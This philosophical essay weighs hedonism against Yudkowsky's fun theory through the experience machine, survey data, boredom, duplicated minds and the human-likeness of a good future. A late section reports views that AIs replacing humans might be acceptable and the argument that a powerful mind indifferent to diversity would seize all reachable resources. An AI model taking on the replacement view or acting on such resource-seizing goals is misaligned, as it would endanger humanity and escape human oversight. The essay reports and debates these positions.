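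Nozick asks you to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain through electrodes, so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. You choose the experiences in advance, and once in the tank you believe they are real. He asks whether you would plug in for life. To exclude side issues, he says that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs your help, and that you should ignore the question of who will maintain the machines. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, also quotes a 1989 version, in which you can choose from a library of suggestions and will not remember having entered.

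Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and in *The Experience Machine* he uses further machines to work out why. One possible reason is that we care about what we are like as well as what we experience, but we still wouldn't plug in after a transformation machine had given us any character we wanted. Another is that we want to make a difference to the world, but a result machine, which would produce whatever results we would have produced ourselves, doesn't seem to be what we want either. Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us.

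The usual argument against hedonism stipulates that life in the tank would feel much better than life outside. Most people would still refuse it, even leaving aside their duties to others. On this argument, the best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. If so, hedonism is false. Buscicchi prefers this version to a cruder one, which assumes that anything most people value for its own sake must be good for them. But a hedonist can still dispute both claims about the best explanation. Ben Bramble's *Experience Machine* (2016) suggests that Nozick thought reflecting on the case simply reveals that hedonism is false, without any such inference.

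### What you would choose and what would be good for you

You might refuse the machine for reasons that have nothing to do with your own good. A father could think a lifetime of bliss would be best for him and still not abandon his children to get it. Nozick told readers to ignore such duties, but survey respondents write things like "I cannot ignore my husband and son." They also find it hard to separate a good life from a morally good one. Buscicchi describes a study in which Sven Nyholm told 182 undergraduates about a doctor who finds his work fulfilling but often upsetting. Students agreed more strongly that the doctor was happy when he worked for the Red Cross (4.63 on a seven-point scale) than when he worked in a Nazi death camp (3.54), although the descriptions of his feelings were the same.

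Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, avoids this problem by comparing the value of two lives instead of asking what anyone would choose. Adam has a good life in a Western country. Bill has exactly the same experiences, moment by moment, but has them in a machine. His mother died giving birth to him, nobody else knew she was pregnant, and a robot plugged him in straight away. So nobody misses or neglects Bill, and he has no earlier life to give up and no memory for the machine to erase. Hedonism implies that Bill's life is as good for him as Adam's is for Adam. Lin expects most of us to think Adam's life is better, and says this gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

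The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a similar case without the machine. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact his wife has cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner has been embezzling from the firm. This is easier to imagine than Bill's life, but it is a worse test, because we may be reacting partly to how badly the others behaved, or suspecting that he must have noticed something.

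Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, object to comparisons between equally pleasant lives. Someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure counts should still choose Adam's life over Bill's, because it offers a 5 percent chance of an extra good without any loss of pleasure. Buscicchi compares this to preferring a house with health insurance to the same house without it. That preference shows only that the insurance might be worth something.

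I think this objection works well against arguments from what people would choose, but less well against Lin's question, which asks which life is better. The 95 percent hedonist should answer "probably neither". Somebody who confidently says "Adam's" must be more doubtful about hedonism than that. But Lin's comparison can't show how much pleasure contact with reality is worth, and we would need to know that to weigh it against the far greater pleasure in hedonium.

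### The surveys

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested Nozick's original case on first-year philosophy and marketing students. Three years earlier, Felipe De Brigard had reversed the case by asking philosophy students to imagine being told that scientists had plugged them into an experience machine by mistake. They could return to their real life, or stay and forget what they had been told. Some learned nothing about their real life. Others learned that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

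Weijers thought De Brigard had shown that people tend to stick with the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To reduce this bias, he asked other students what would be best for Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris will remember nothing of the choice, and his life in the machine would be much more enjoyable. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave a similar case to people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but made the two lives equally happy. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's machine with a daily pill that makes nearly all your experiences pleasant and has no harmful long-term effects.

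| Survey | Choice | Chose reality or refused the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% (66 of 79) |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 13% (3 of 24) |
| Weijers | Boris, with a much more enjoyable machine | about 45% of 77 |
| Cosker-Rowland | Boris, with equally happy lives | 90% (73 of 81) |
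| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 47% |

Some people refuse the machine because they don't accept the terms of the scenario. They worry, for instance, that the machine will break down, although the scenario says it won't. Buscicchi reports that 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey rejected the terms in this way. Without them, about 44 people refused and 13 accepted, so 77 percent still preferred reality. If people gave their real reasons, disbelief explains only a small part of the majority.

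Philosophers don't seem much better than other people at accepting the story. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, about 77 percent of professional philosophers said they would not enter the machine, and about 13 percent said they would. Richard Carrier complains that such answers are largely useless because we don't know the reasons for them. Guido Löhr did collect reasons, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to Buscicchi, 46 percent of the philosophers who favoured reality had misread or resisted some part of the story, compared with 39 percent of other people. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version of the story to the next.

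Status quo bias is harder to measure. De Brigard's best evidence for it is the Monaco case, where half of the people chose to stay in the machine even though they could have had both reality and great wealth. The prison case shows much less, because you can value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. As Cosker-Rowland points out, the bias in De Brigard's cases favours the machine, so they don't show what people would prefer without the bias. Basil Smith has suggested that people stay because they want to keep their relationships, which would be a reason and not a bias. But if their friends in the machine are simulations, people who stay for their sake can't care very much whether their friends are real.

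In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the bias explanation and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. I don't find that example very helpful, because the other people in Second Life are real.

Boris's case gives better evidence, but the 55 percent majority came from only 77 students, and tossing 77 fair coins would give at least that large a share of heads about a quarter of the time. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts. The results were not clearly different when he removed the half-and-half history, although in an earlier trial 60 percent had chosen the machine with that history and 48 percent without it. Much of the change from Nozick's case therefore seems to come from cleaner wording and from choosing for somebody else. Choosing for a stranger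 probably reduces status quo bias, but people may also choose comfort for strangers when they would want something more demanding for themselves.

Even after these changes, nearly half the students thought Boris should give up a much more enjoyable life to live in reality. When the two lives were equally happy, almost everyone thought he should choose reality. They couldn't answer that it made no difference, but only one of the 73 who chose reality said they would have done so. Most of the 73 gave reasons to do with reality mattering in itself. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant. Cosker-Rowland suggests that many people think contact with reality is good for us, but that a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh it. This additive mixed view fits the figures well.

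### False beliefs and no beliefs

Bill believes he has a wife and a job and that he climbed a mountain last summer, and he is wrong about all of it. A mind in hedonium, as people usually imagine it, has no beliefs, so it can't be deceived. If Bill's life is worse than Adam's because Bill is deceived, that gives us no reason to value hedonium less.

Joe Carlsmith's *Contact with reality* points out that stories about experience machines often leave open whether there are other conscious people in your simulated world, how wrong you are about that world and the one outside, and whether you know that you are in a machine. These questions all have answers in Bill's case. For a mind that only feels bliss, we can say only that it is alone, because the questions about error don't arise.

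This causes a difficulty for fun theory's claim about contact with reality. People sometimes wake up cheerful for no reason, and few of us think their good mood is worth less than if they had just received good news. That counts against a strict reading of the claim, on which any feeling without an external referent loses some of its worth. On a more plausible reading, a feeling loses worth when it presents something unreal as real, as a feeling of discovery does when nothing has been discovered. Hedonium passes that test, and it would pass even if all pleasure had to be about something, just as the mind that delights in its own warmth passes Feldman's truth adjustment.

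In these surveys, the closest test of pleasure without deception is Hindriks and Douven's pill. People who take it still see the world as it is and still have their real friends, and 53 percent of respondents accepted it, compared with 29 percent for the machine. Buscicchi thinks the pill raises a different question about whether our feelings should suit what is happening to us. You might refuse it because you don't want to enjoy your brother's funeral. That objection doesn't apply to hedonium either, because nothing happens to such a mind that would make its bliss inappropriate.

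But people who take the pill also keep their work and the people they love, and a mind in hedonium has neither. To see whether this matters even without deception, imagine that Clara enters the machine with her memory intact. She spends fifty years among pleasant scenes that she knows are unreal, and never pretends that the figures in them are her friends. Her sister has an equally pleasant life with a husband she loves and an orchard she planted. If Clara's life still seems worse, the reason can't be a false belief. It seems to be that she lacks love and achievement, which hedonium also lacks.

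### The hedonist's answer

A hedonist can first argue that the minds in hedonium aren't deprived of anything. Clara could have had a husband and an orchard, but a mind in hedonium never wanted either and could not have had them, and we don't pity an earthworm for having no career. This is a fair reply to the claim that hedonium would be a misfortune for the minds in it, but it doesn't help much in deciding which future to create. If nobody makes the hedonium, nobody will miss its bliss, yet the hedonist still counts the absence of that bliss as a loss. A fun theorist can likewise count the absence of love and achievement as a loss, even if nobody misses them.

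A hedonist can also try to explain why Clara's life seems worse. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to live in reality, so our dislike of the machine is not evidence against hedonism. But Buscicchi finds no specific evidence that pleasure influences our reactions to the machine that much, and Lin argues that such an explanation would not support hedonism even if it were true. Similarly, if all our values had developed because they helped our ancestors reproduce, that would not show that reproduction is the only good.

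I think the hedonist's best answer is to accept for the sake of argument that love and achievement are good, and then point out that most people will trade them for enough pleasure. About half of Weijers's students let Boris give up reality for a more enjoyable life, and hedonium would contain far more pleasure than that. But the students did not have the option of giving Boris a single pleasure that never changed. The scenario described life in the machine as an unpredictable roller-coaster ride, more varied than his life outside, in which he would seem to make his own decisions, strive for goals and sometimes feel grief.

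## Does repetition make a good experience worth less?

Weijers gave Boris a varied life in the machine, but he could have offered him one perfect afternoon, replayed until Boris died. Boris wouldn't have to get bored, because engineers who could hide the machine from him could also erase his memory of the afternoon each evening. A mind in hedonium wouldn't need its memory erased, because nobody would build it with the capacity for boredom.

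Boredom can be a feeling, such as restlessness in a long meeting, or a signal to try something else, which a machine might have without feeling anything. Neither can count against hedonium. The feeling would lower the hedonistic total, but hedonium contains none of it, and a mind with nothing to look for has no use for the signal. When people call the hedonium future boring, they usually mean that its sameness makes it worth less even though no mind in it objects, and only this judgment can count against it.

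Whether agents value novelty for its own sake affects what sort of future we should expect. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent that didn't would explore for a while and then repeat its best option. His critics reply that curiosity is useful to nearly any agent, so we needn't worry that novelty will disappear.

### When exploring pays

Suppose Ines has $T$ evenings left in a town. She knows a café where an evening is worth 5 to her. There is also a new place, with a one in five chance of being worth 10 every evening and otherwise worth nothing. If she sticks with the café, she gets $5T$. If she tries the new place tonight, she gets 2 on average, and afterwards she can go to whichever of the two is better, which is worth $0.2\times10+0.8\times5=6$ an evening on average. Her expected total is

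$$2+6(T-1)=6T-4.$$

Exploring gives her more than $5T$ only if she has more than four evenings left. With ten evenings, she gets 56 instead of 50. With three, she gets 14 instead of 15, because she has too little time to benefit from a good discovery. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky wonders in passing whether older people tolerate repetition better for this reason.

If 10 is the most an evening can be worth, Ines also has no reason to keep exploring once she finds a good place. If the town has many new places with the same odds, she should keep trying them until she finds a good one or has only four evenings left. With a million evenings, she would on average find one on her fifth attempt and spend the other 999,995 evenings there. Yudkowsky's claim holds easily in this example.

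The critics can point out that Ines's problem is unusually simple. A civilization looking for the best way to make paperclips, or bliss, might have a great deal to learn. If it had a billion years and could raise its output by 1 percent, it could produce nothing for almost ten million years while it learned how and still come out ahead. It would then spend the remaining 99 percent of its time on repetition.

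Changing surroundings give an agent a more lasting reason to explore. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, describe a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its payoff rises or falls by 1 each round with equal probability. The second machine's expected payoff stays at 0, but the longer a player ignores it, the less they know about what it currently pays. After 100 rounds, there is about a 46 percent chance that it pays more than the first. An efficient player should therefore check it now and then, as long as enough rounds remain to use what they learn.

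That answers a version of Yudkowsky's claim in which exploration stops completely, but it gives little support for valuing novelty, because the player checks the second machine only because it might pay more. Skill can also reduce variety. Beginners at a game have few good strategies and intermediate players have many, but perfect play may leave very few. Players have finished *Elden Ring*, a video game that challenges even experts for hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place.

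The agents who explore also don't have to be the ones who enjoy the results. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who replay the most exciting level of the best video game ever made while machines without feelings search for a better one. Any discovery can be copied to everyone, so a thousand searchers might serve a trillion players. The critics are probably right that curiosity would survive in nearly any advanced civilization, but it could be limited to a tiny part of that civilization.

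### What boredom does for people

Agrawal and colleagues propose that human boredom tracks the value of exploring. On their account, an activity's value is the reward you expect from it now plus the value of what it will teach you for later choices. You get bored when that total is low compared with the alternatives. They treat fatigue as a different signal, one to stop and let the brain work through what it already knows.

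*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* reports three experiments by Geana and colleagues. In the first, people had to predict a series of numbers between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn to make better guesses. In another, every number was equally likely, and in a third, the experimenters told people each number in advance. People reported more boredom when they were learning less.

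In the second experiment, people could switch between versions. They spent the most time on the version with numbers they could learn about, even though they would have earned the most from the version that gave them the answers. In the third, people chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, knowing what task would come next. Those who expected a more interesting task found the current one more boring, although they couldn't leave it early. People who were more bored also explored the two options more.

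These results support Yudkowsky's idea that learning matters more than mere change. A stream of random numbers is always new, but there is nothing to learn from it, and Agrawal and colleagues count it, along with the trivially easy version, as a task that bores people. The people who gave up money for something to learn also behaved as Yudkowsky would predict if humans have come to value exploring for its own sake. But a hedonist can say they were paying to avoid an unpleasant feeling, and the experiments don't rule that out. The experiments are also only about when people get bored, so they can't show whether a pleasant experience is worth less the second time if nobody is bored by it.

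### A pleasure you have had before

Some hedonists think repetition does make a good experience worth less. Ben Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's life unless it feels different from the pleasures they have had before. He uses this to answer Feldman's case of Porky, a man who spends many contented years having sex with pigs and has no friends, no interesting knowledge and no other pleasures. Most people think Porky's life is not very good, however long it lasts. Bramble says it is not very good partly because bodily pleasures soon start to feel the same, whereas each friend, film or branch of learning brings a different pleasure.

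Heathwood objected that Porky could visit new farms, move on to other animals and try drugs. Bramble doubts that this would give Porky many new kinds of pleasure, since he doesn't care about the scenery or the pigs' personalities.

A harder case for Bramble is someone who loves the same coffee every morning. He replies that some of these pleasures are subtly new, because the company or the conversation changes. The rest may still be useful because they relax us, keep us going, and remind us what pleasure is like until the next new one comes. This is a good explanation of why coffee matters in a busy life, but it implies that enjoying the ten-thousandth identical cup has no value in itself.

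Bramble is still a hedonist in one important sense, because he thinks only experience affects how well a life goes. But he denies that a hedonist has to value pleasures strictly in proportion to how pleasant they are. The hedonistic total weights pleasures this way, so a hedonist who agrees with Bramble has to give it up.

In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019), Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira pose a dilemma for him about whether repeated pains count. If they do, pain and pleasure follow implausibly different rules. You would have to give up fifty years of delightful but familiar breakfasts to avoid one familiar headache, unless the breakfasts led to something new. If repeated pains don't count, an eternity of suffering can be as good for someone as an eternity of pleasure. Suppose two immortals go through every kind of pleasure and pain they are capable of in their first thousand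 years, and then one repeats only the pleasures and the other only the agonies. Their lives would be equally good, because nothing after the first thousand years would count.

The dilemma seems to refute the claim that repeated experiences add *nothing*. It is a weaker objection to the claim that repeated pleasures add a little less each time, though defenders of that claim still have to account for pain.

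### Running the same mind twice

Bramble's rule applies only within one life, so an engineer could get around it by making many short-lived minds, as with the limits Kraut considered for the oyster. Those minds are repetitive only when compared with each other, and if they are exactly alike, it isn't obvious that they have more than one experience between them.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states produce two experiences that feel the same or only one experience. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, a galaxy of identical blissful minds contains no more pleasure than one of them, so even someone who cares only about total pleasure has no reason to build a second.

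Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would cause no additional pain. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Whether you felt anything would also depend on distant strangers. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

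He also argues that if identical experiences merged into one, we could not trust our measurements. In an infinite universe, instruments will malfunction in every possible way, so some observers will get badly wrong readings of the temperature of space. We can trust our own reading only because accurate readings are far more common than wrong ones. With merging, each possible reading would count only once, so accurate readings would no longer be more common.

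The philosopher Arnold Zuboff disagrees. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces of the two brains, one small pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side of the table without moving across it at any moment. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides from the start. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who is who, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever person we assign them to.

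Duplication becomes harder to accept when the copies are computers. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a conscious mind and splitting every wire and component down the middle with a thin sheet of insulation. The current flows just as before, but a disturbance in one half would no longer have to affect the other. Bostrom thinks this is where one mind becomes two. If he is right, an engineer could double the pleasure in such a computer just by adding the insulation. Bostrom also argues that if the parts are unreliable, there can in some cases be a fractional number of identical experiences.

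Some people take such cases as a sign that the question has no answer. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so can't matter. But plenty of things that matter have vague boundaries. It may be unclear exactly when one computer becomes two, but two people with toothache on different continents are clearly two people, even if their brains happened to match. Bostrom's arguments about pain seem strong enough to justify accepting Duplication, at least in clear cases like this.

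### What the next copy adds

Two identical experiences might be worth less than twice as much as one. Wei Dai illustrates this with a thought experiment in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. You learn that you live in a simulation, and that 100 exact copies of it are running on separate computers. The operators are almost out of money. They can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or they can take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. Both options preserve one copy on average. Wei Dai would keep the single copy and expects most people to agree.

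A commenter suggested that this was ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that caution about money makes sense because your first hundred dollars help you more than your last hundred. To justify the same caution about simulations, they argued, we would still have to explain why the last simulation is worth less than the first.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, imagines a cosmos that begins with a Big Bang, eventually collapses, and then either ends or repeats exactly. He considers whether a second run would add as much value as the first, add less, add none, or make the whole worse than a single run. He was torn between these views in an earlier blog post, *Duplicating the Universe* (2015), but in the 2023 paper he favours the view that a repeat adds value, though perhaps less than the original.

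Schwitzgebel's main argument is about an imaginary goldfish with a thirty-second memory (he knows that real goldfish remember for longer). It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, and is delighted each time to meet the same stones and fish. Schwitzgebel says that if you stopped it and explained the situation, it would still want to go on, and you would harm it by preventing it. He grants that there may be something special about a first time, but suspects that our high regard for uniqueness is partly "market thinking". A billion copies of the *Mona Lisa* would each sell for very little because they wouldn't be scarce, but they might be just as beautiful as the original.

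To see what diminishing value would mean, let one copy of a blissful life be worth 1. We can then compare full value for every copy with two slower rules:

$$V_{\text{root}}(n)=\sqrt n,\qquad V_{\text{log}}(n)=\log_2(1+n).$$

| Copies | Full value | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 million | 39.9 |

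On the square-root rule, the $n$th copy adds $\sqrt n-\sqrt{n-1}$, so the millionth adds about 0.0005. On the logarithmic rule, the millionth adds about 0.0000014. If 100 different lives, each worth 1, are worth 100 together, it would take 10,000 identical lives to match them on the square-root rule and more than $10^{30}$ on the logarithmic rule. So people who agree that each additional copy adds less value can still disagree enormously about how much a uniform future is worth.

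Under both rules, the total grows without limit even though the amount each repetition adds shrinks towards zero. Schwitzgebel says that endless repetition has infinite value if this amount doesn't shrink towards zero, but that condition is stricter than he needs. For the total to have a ceiling, the amount would have to shrink faster, as it did under the rule that halved the value of each extra year of the oyster's life.

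Diminishing value explains Wei Dai's preference very well. Under the square-root rule, keeping one copy for certain is worth 1, while the gamble, a 1 percent chance of a value of 10, is worth 0.1. One reader then suggested that indifference would look more reasonable if somebody else had guaranteed the survival of 50 more copies. The same rule supports this, since the safe option would then be worth 7.14 and the gamble 7.12.

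### Pain, fairness and near-copies

These rules are much harder to apply to pain. Suppose a woman has a kidney stone, and 9,999 exact duplicates of her are suffering in the same way on other planets. On the square-root rule, curing her would do only one two-hundredth as much good as if she were the only one. With infinitely many duplicates, it would do no good at all. But her pain is exactly as bad for her either way, and the duplicates should not affect a doctor's decision to treat her. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom makes the related point that when we judge an act in a finite world, we should consider how much difference it makes in absolute terms, not how small a part it is of everything that happens.

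We could discount copies of pleasure and count every pain in full. There is some reason to treat them differently, since the woman exists and needs help, while nobody suffers if we don't create another blissful mind. But this is a distinction between helping someone and creating someone. The goldfish exists too, and its next lap seems to matter however many identical goldfish are swimming elsewhere. If so, the discount should apply only when we decide which happy minds to create.

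In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, a reader imagined nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all with equally good lives, and supposed that eight of the ten must die. The reader thought we should obviously keep Alice and one Bob. Something does seem to be lost if there is no Alice left. But a fair lottery would give everyone a 20 percent chance of survival, whereas keeping Alice gives each Bob only about 11 percent. A Bob could reasonably complain that he has as much to lose as she does. If we were choosing which two minds to create, nobody could complain, and the case for one of each would be much stronger.

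Anyone who discounts repetition also has to define what counts as a copy. One of Schwitzgebel's readers thought an exact repetition adds nothing, but a second world is worth as much as the first if people's actions differ a little. The reader admitted that this makes value jump somewhere between exact and approximate copies. Schwitzgebel agreed that one minor difference shouldn't matter so much, and thought this was a reason either to count exact copies in full or to discount approximate copies too.

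The jump would also make the discount easy to avoid. An engineer could give each of a million blissful minds a very slightly different sensation of warmth. If any felt difference restored full value, the minds would together be worth a million instead of 1,000. Even using only 1,000 designs, with 1,000 copies of each, would raise the total to about 31,600 under the square-root rule.

To avoid a sudden jump, we could let the value of a further mind rise gradually with how different it is from the others. But then we have to ask how different ordinary people are from each other. Yudkowsky mentions aliens with stricter standards than ours, who might look at one day in one human life and take no interest in the rest of us. If similarity reduces value, their standards would make almost all of humanity nearly worthless, and it isn't clear why our standards should be the right ones.

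Another of Schwitzgebel's readers argued that we already treat near-copies as unimportant. The lives of farmed cows are probably almost indistinguishable, and the reader, a vegetarian, would not mind if their numbers fell a million-fold. But we might feel this way because the cows have bad lives, or because we don't think cows who are never born miss anything. We would need to know how the reader felt about a million very similar, very happy cows.

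### One long life or many short ones

Diminishing value has a further problem within a single life, because a steady feeling doesn't come divided into copies. If we treat an hour of unchanging bliss as 60 identical minutes, the square-root rule makes it worth about 7.7 minutes of bliss. If we treat it as 3,600 identical seconds, the rule makes it worth only 60 seconds. A defender of the rule has to say how long an experience lasts before it starts to repeat, but an unchanging feeling has no natural dividing points. Separate minds are easier to count, except in cases like the sliced computer.

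The reasons for wanting variety are different too. A person can become wiser, get to know someone better, or tire of an old joke, so variety can be good *for them*. In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman examine an argument by Bernard Williams, whose followers hold that we have no self-interested reason to live forever, or even that an endless life would have to be bad for creatures like us. In *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), Schwitzgebel says an immortal faces an unattractive choice between forgetting and repeating themselves endlessly, and changing so much that they may have no more reason to care about their future self than about a stranger. Someone who takes the second possibility seriously might prefer a good deal of repetition.

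None of this applies to variety across lives. An exact copy of you on a distant planet can't bore you or make your friendships shallower. Any loss must be to the world as a whole, as a library would be worse if every book in it were the same novel, however good.

So a person can consistently care about variety within lives but not across them, or the reverse. Someone who wants variety only within lives should have no objection to copying one rich human life around every star, and may not object to hedonium either, as long as each mind in it lives briefly. Someone who wants variety only across lives would object to both the copied human life and the short-lived minds, but could still accept a single mind that enjoyed one perfect afternoon forever.

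## How human-like must a valuable future be?

A species that had never evolved boredom might see nothing wrong with replaying one perfect afternoon forever. It might ask why humans' dislike of repetition should determine what the universe ought to contain. The same question applies to friendship, discovery and the rest of fun theory's list, since Yudkowsky drew it from what humans enjoy and admire. Hedonists seem less open to this objection, because they value pleasure in any mind. But Yudkowsky doesn't require a valuable future to be as human-like as his list suggests.

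### Bodies, motives and approval

A future might be human-like in its inhabitants' bodies and customs, with two-legged people who marry and eat breakfast. It might be human-like in their motives, so that the inhabitants, whatever they look like, want some of the things we want. Or it might be human-like only in that humans would approve of it if they understood it and thought about it carefully.

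Fun theory doesn't require human bodies or customs. The strange beings Yudkowsky welcomes in *Value is Fragile* don't resemble him "even in their own imaginations". In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. In *Losing the Future*, part of its online supplement, they write that they don't much care whether our descendants in a billion years will have two eyes or five. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say it would be dystopian for civilization to keep the values of 21st-century humans forever, and they ask readers to imagine that morality had stopped changing thousands of years ago.

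*In Praise of Boredom* gives the best support for requiring human-like motives. It lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities that might make aliens our friends. Yudkowsky treats the three together, although consciousness is a capacity rather than a motive. He calls making such a list a fool's errand, but thinks that losing any one of the three would remove most of the future's expected value. The aliens' boredom would also have to be roughly like ours. If they tired of things much faster, they would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play a game for long enough to get good at it. We could recognize the skill in each new piece of their art, and still find it fresh, if their boredom resembled ours.

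This can be reconciled with Yudkowsky's welcome for beings whose objectives make no sense to us, because we can recognize a motive without understanding its object. A tone-deaf person can still see that a violinist loves music, and that she moves on to harder pieces as she masters easier ones. Yudkowsky could likewise recognize curiosity in aliens without knowing what they were curious about.

Approval by human standards is a looser requirement, and it fits *Value is Fragile* best. Yudkowsky writes there that we only abandon an old rule because of some higher standard. So our descendants could give up even sympathy or boredom, provided that the standards we use to revise our values favoured the change. For example, a civilization of solitary creatures, like very clever octopuses, might meet only to mate and spend happy centuries exploring the sea floor. They would have no sympathy, so by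 the short list most of the value would be lost. But many people who learned about them in detail might be glad that they existed.

Yudkowsky also says that a good future must inherit its goals from human values. But whether a future deserves our approval depends on what its goals are like, rather than where they came from. Friendly aliens could deserve our approval without having a human ancestor, and our great-grandchildren could lose it by coming to enjoy cruelty. Since Yudkowsky allows for friendly aliens, his remark makes most sense as a prediction that futures without this inheritance will very rarely be good.

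Here is how four imaginary futures do on these requirements and on the hedonist's:

| Future | Human bodies and customs | Human-like motives | Human approval, as Yudkowsky would expect it | Positive hedonistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, curious, happy beings with five eyes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human empire with contented masters and miserable slaves | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the numbers |
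| Human-shaped puppets that feel nothing | Outwardly | No | No | No |
| Hedonium | No | No | No | Yes |

A good future also doesn't need every inhabitant to meet the same standard. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It that a diverse civilization with suitable safeguards might want to include aliens who care nothing for variety or sentience. But they oppose giving such a mind absolute power. By the same reasoning, a fun theorist could accept a few planets of hedonium in a future that contained many other things.

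### The charge of parochialism

Some people think even human approval is too narrow a standard. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who accuses him of tying a whole galaxy to the primitive prejudices of some "four-limbed Squishy Things". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a way of training AI through rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed and replaced us. He says that humans succeeded other species and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future.

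The charge has a serious basis, because people have often treated strangers as worthless over differences that turned out not to matter. Yudkowsky says that he grew up on science fiction in which narrow-minded villains enslave aliens because they look different, or machines because they assume silicon can't feel. A critic can add that our values would have shocked many of our ancestors, so if our descendants' values would shock us, our judgment may be what is mistaken.

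The economist Robin Hanson was the reader who suspected that *In Praise of Boredom* described Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not the human one. If he was right, the standard reflects Yudkowsky's views rather than those of humans in general. According to Carlsmith, Hanson also complains that people who warn about AI treat AIs as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values that will steer the future. Hanson points out that future humans may also have values very different from ours.

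Yudkowsky replies that the wish to welcome alien minds is itself a human value that only some humans hold. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to welcome other kinds of mind, so people who give up human values for the sake of openness will lose the openness too. He suspects that those who would let the future go its own way are picturing a strange and wonderful civilization, and that their values stop them from even thinking of a dead universe full of paperclips.

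Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't tolerate everything, because the intolerant may destroy it. They argue that most possible minds don't value diversity. A very powerful such mind would probably take all the resources it could reach and leave no room for other points of view.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to get a diverse future by staying neutral, but it doesn't show that human standards are correct. Imagine a species that loves science and exploration but also believes in rigid hierarchy and duels to the death. That species and ours would each judge the other deficient by its own standards. Yudkowsky can say only that our standards are the ones that move us. He calls the way evolution produced them "morally miraculous", but it looks miraculous only because we judge it by the values it produced.

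A hedonist would also dispute Yudkowsky's claim that only our brains contain a criterion for improving on human morals. If Sinhababu is right that we discover that pleasure is good by attending to it, aliens who feel pleasure could discover this too. A value can exist in human brains without being about humans, as our knowledge of prime numbers does. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a paperclip machine still wouldn't act on that value.

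### Are other humans similar enough?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the fragility of value thesis to humans. If slightly wrong values would ruin a future, we need to know how much people's values differ.

The argument for fragility he considers starts from the fact that two different goals can lead to the same choices in ordinary life, where our options are limited. Suppose Mara values only pleasure, while Tom values pleasure multiplied by learning. They have three ways to spend an evening: a dull film (pleasure 2, learning 2), a walk with a friend (5 and 4) or a lively class (8 and 7). Mara scores these 2, 5 and 8, and Tom scores them 4, 20 and 56, so they agree on the order. If an engineer then offers an evening with pleasure 1,000 and learning 0, Mara ranks it far above the rest and Tom ranks it last. When the range of possibilities is enormous, the option that scores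 highest on one goal may do no better on the other than an option picked at random. Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

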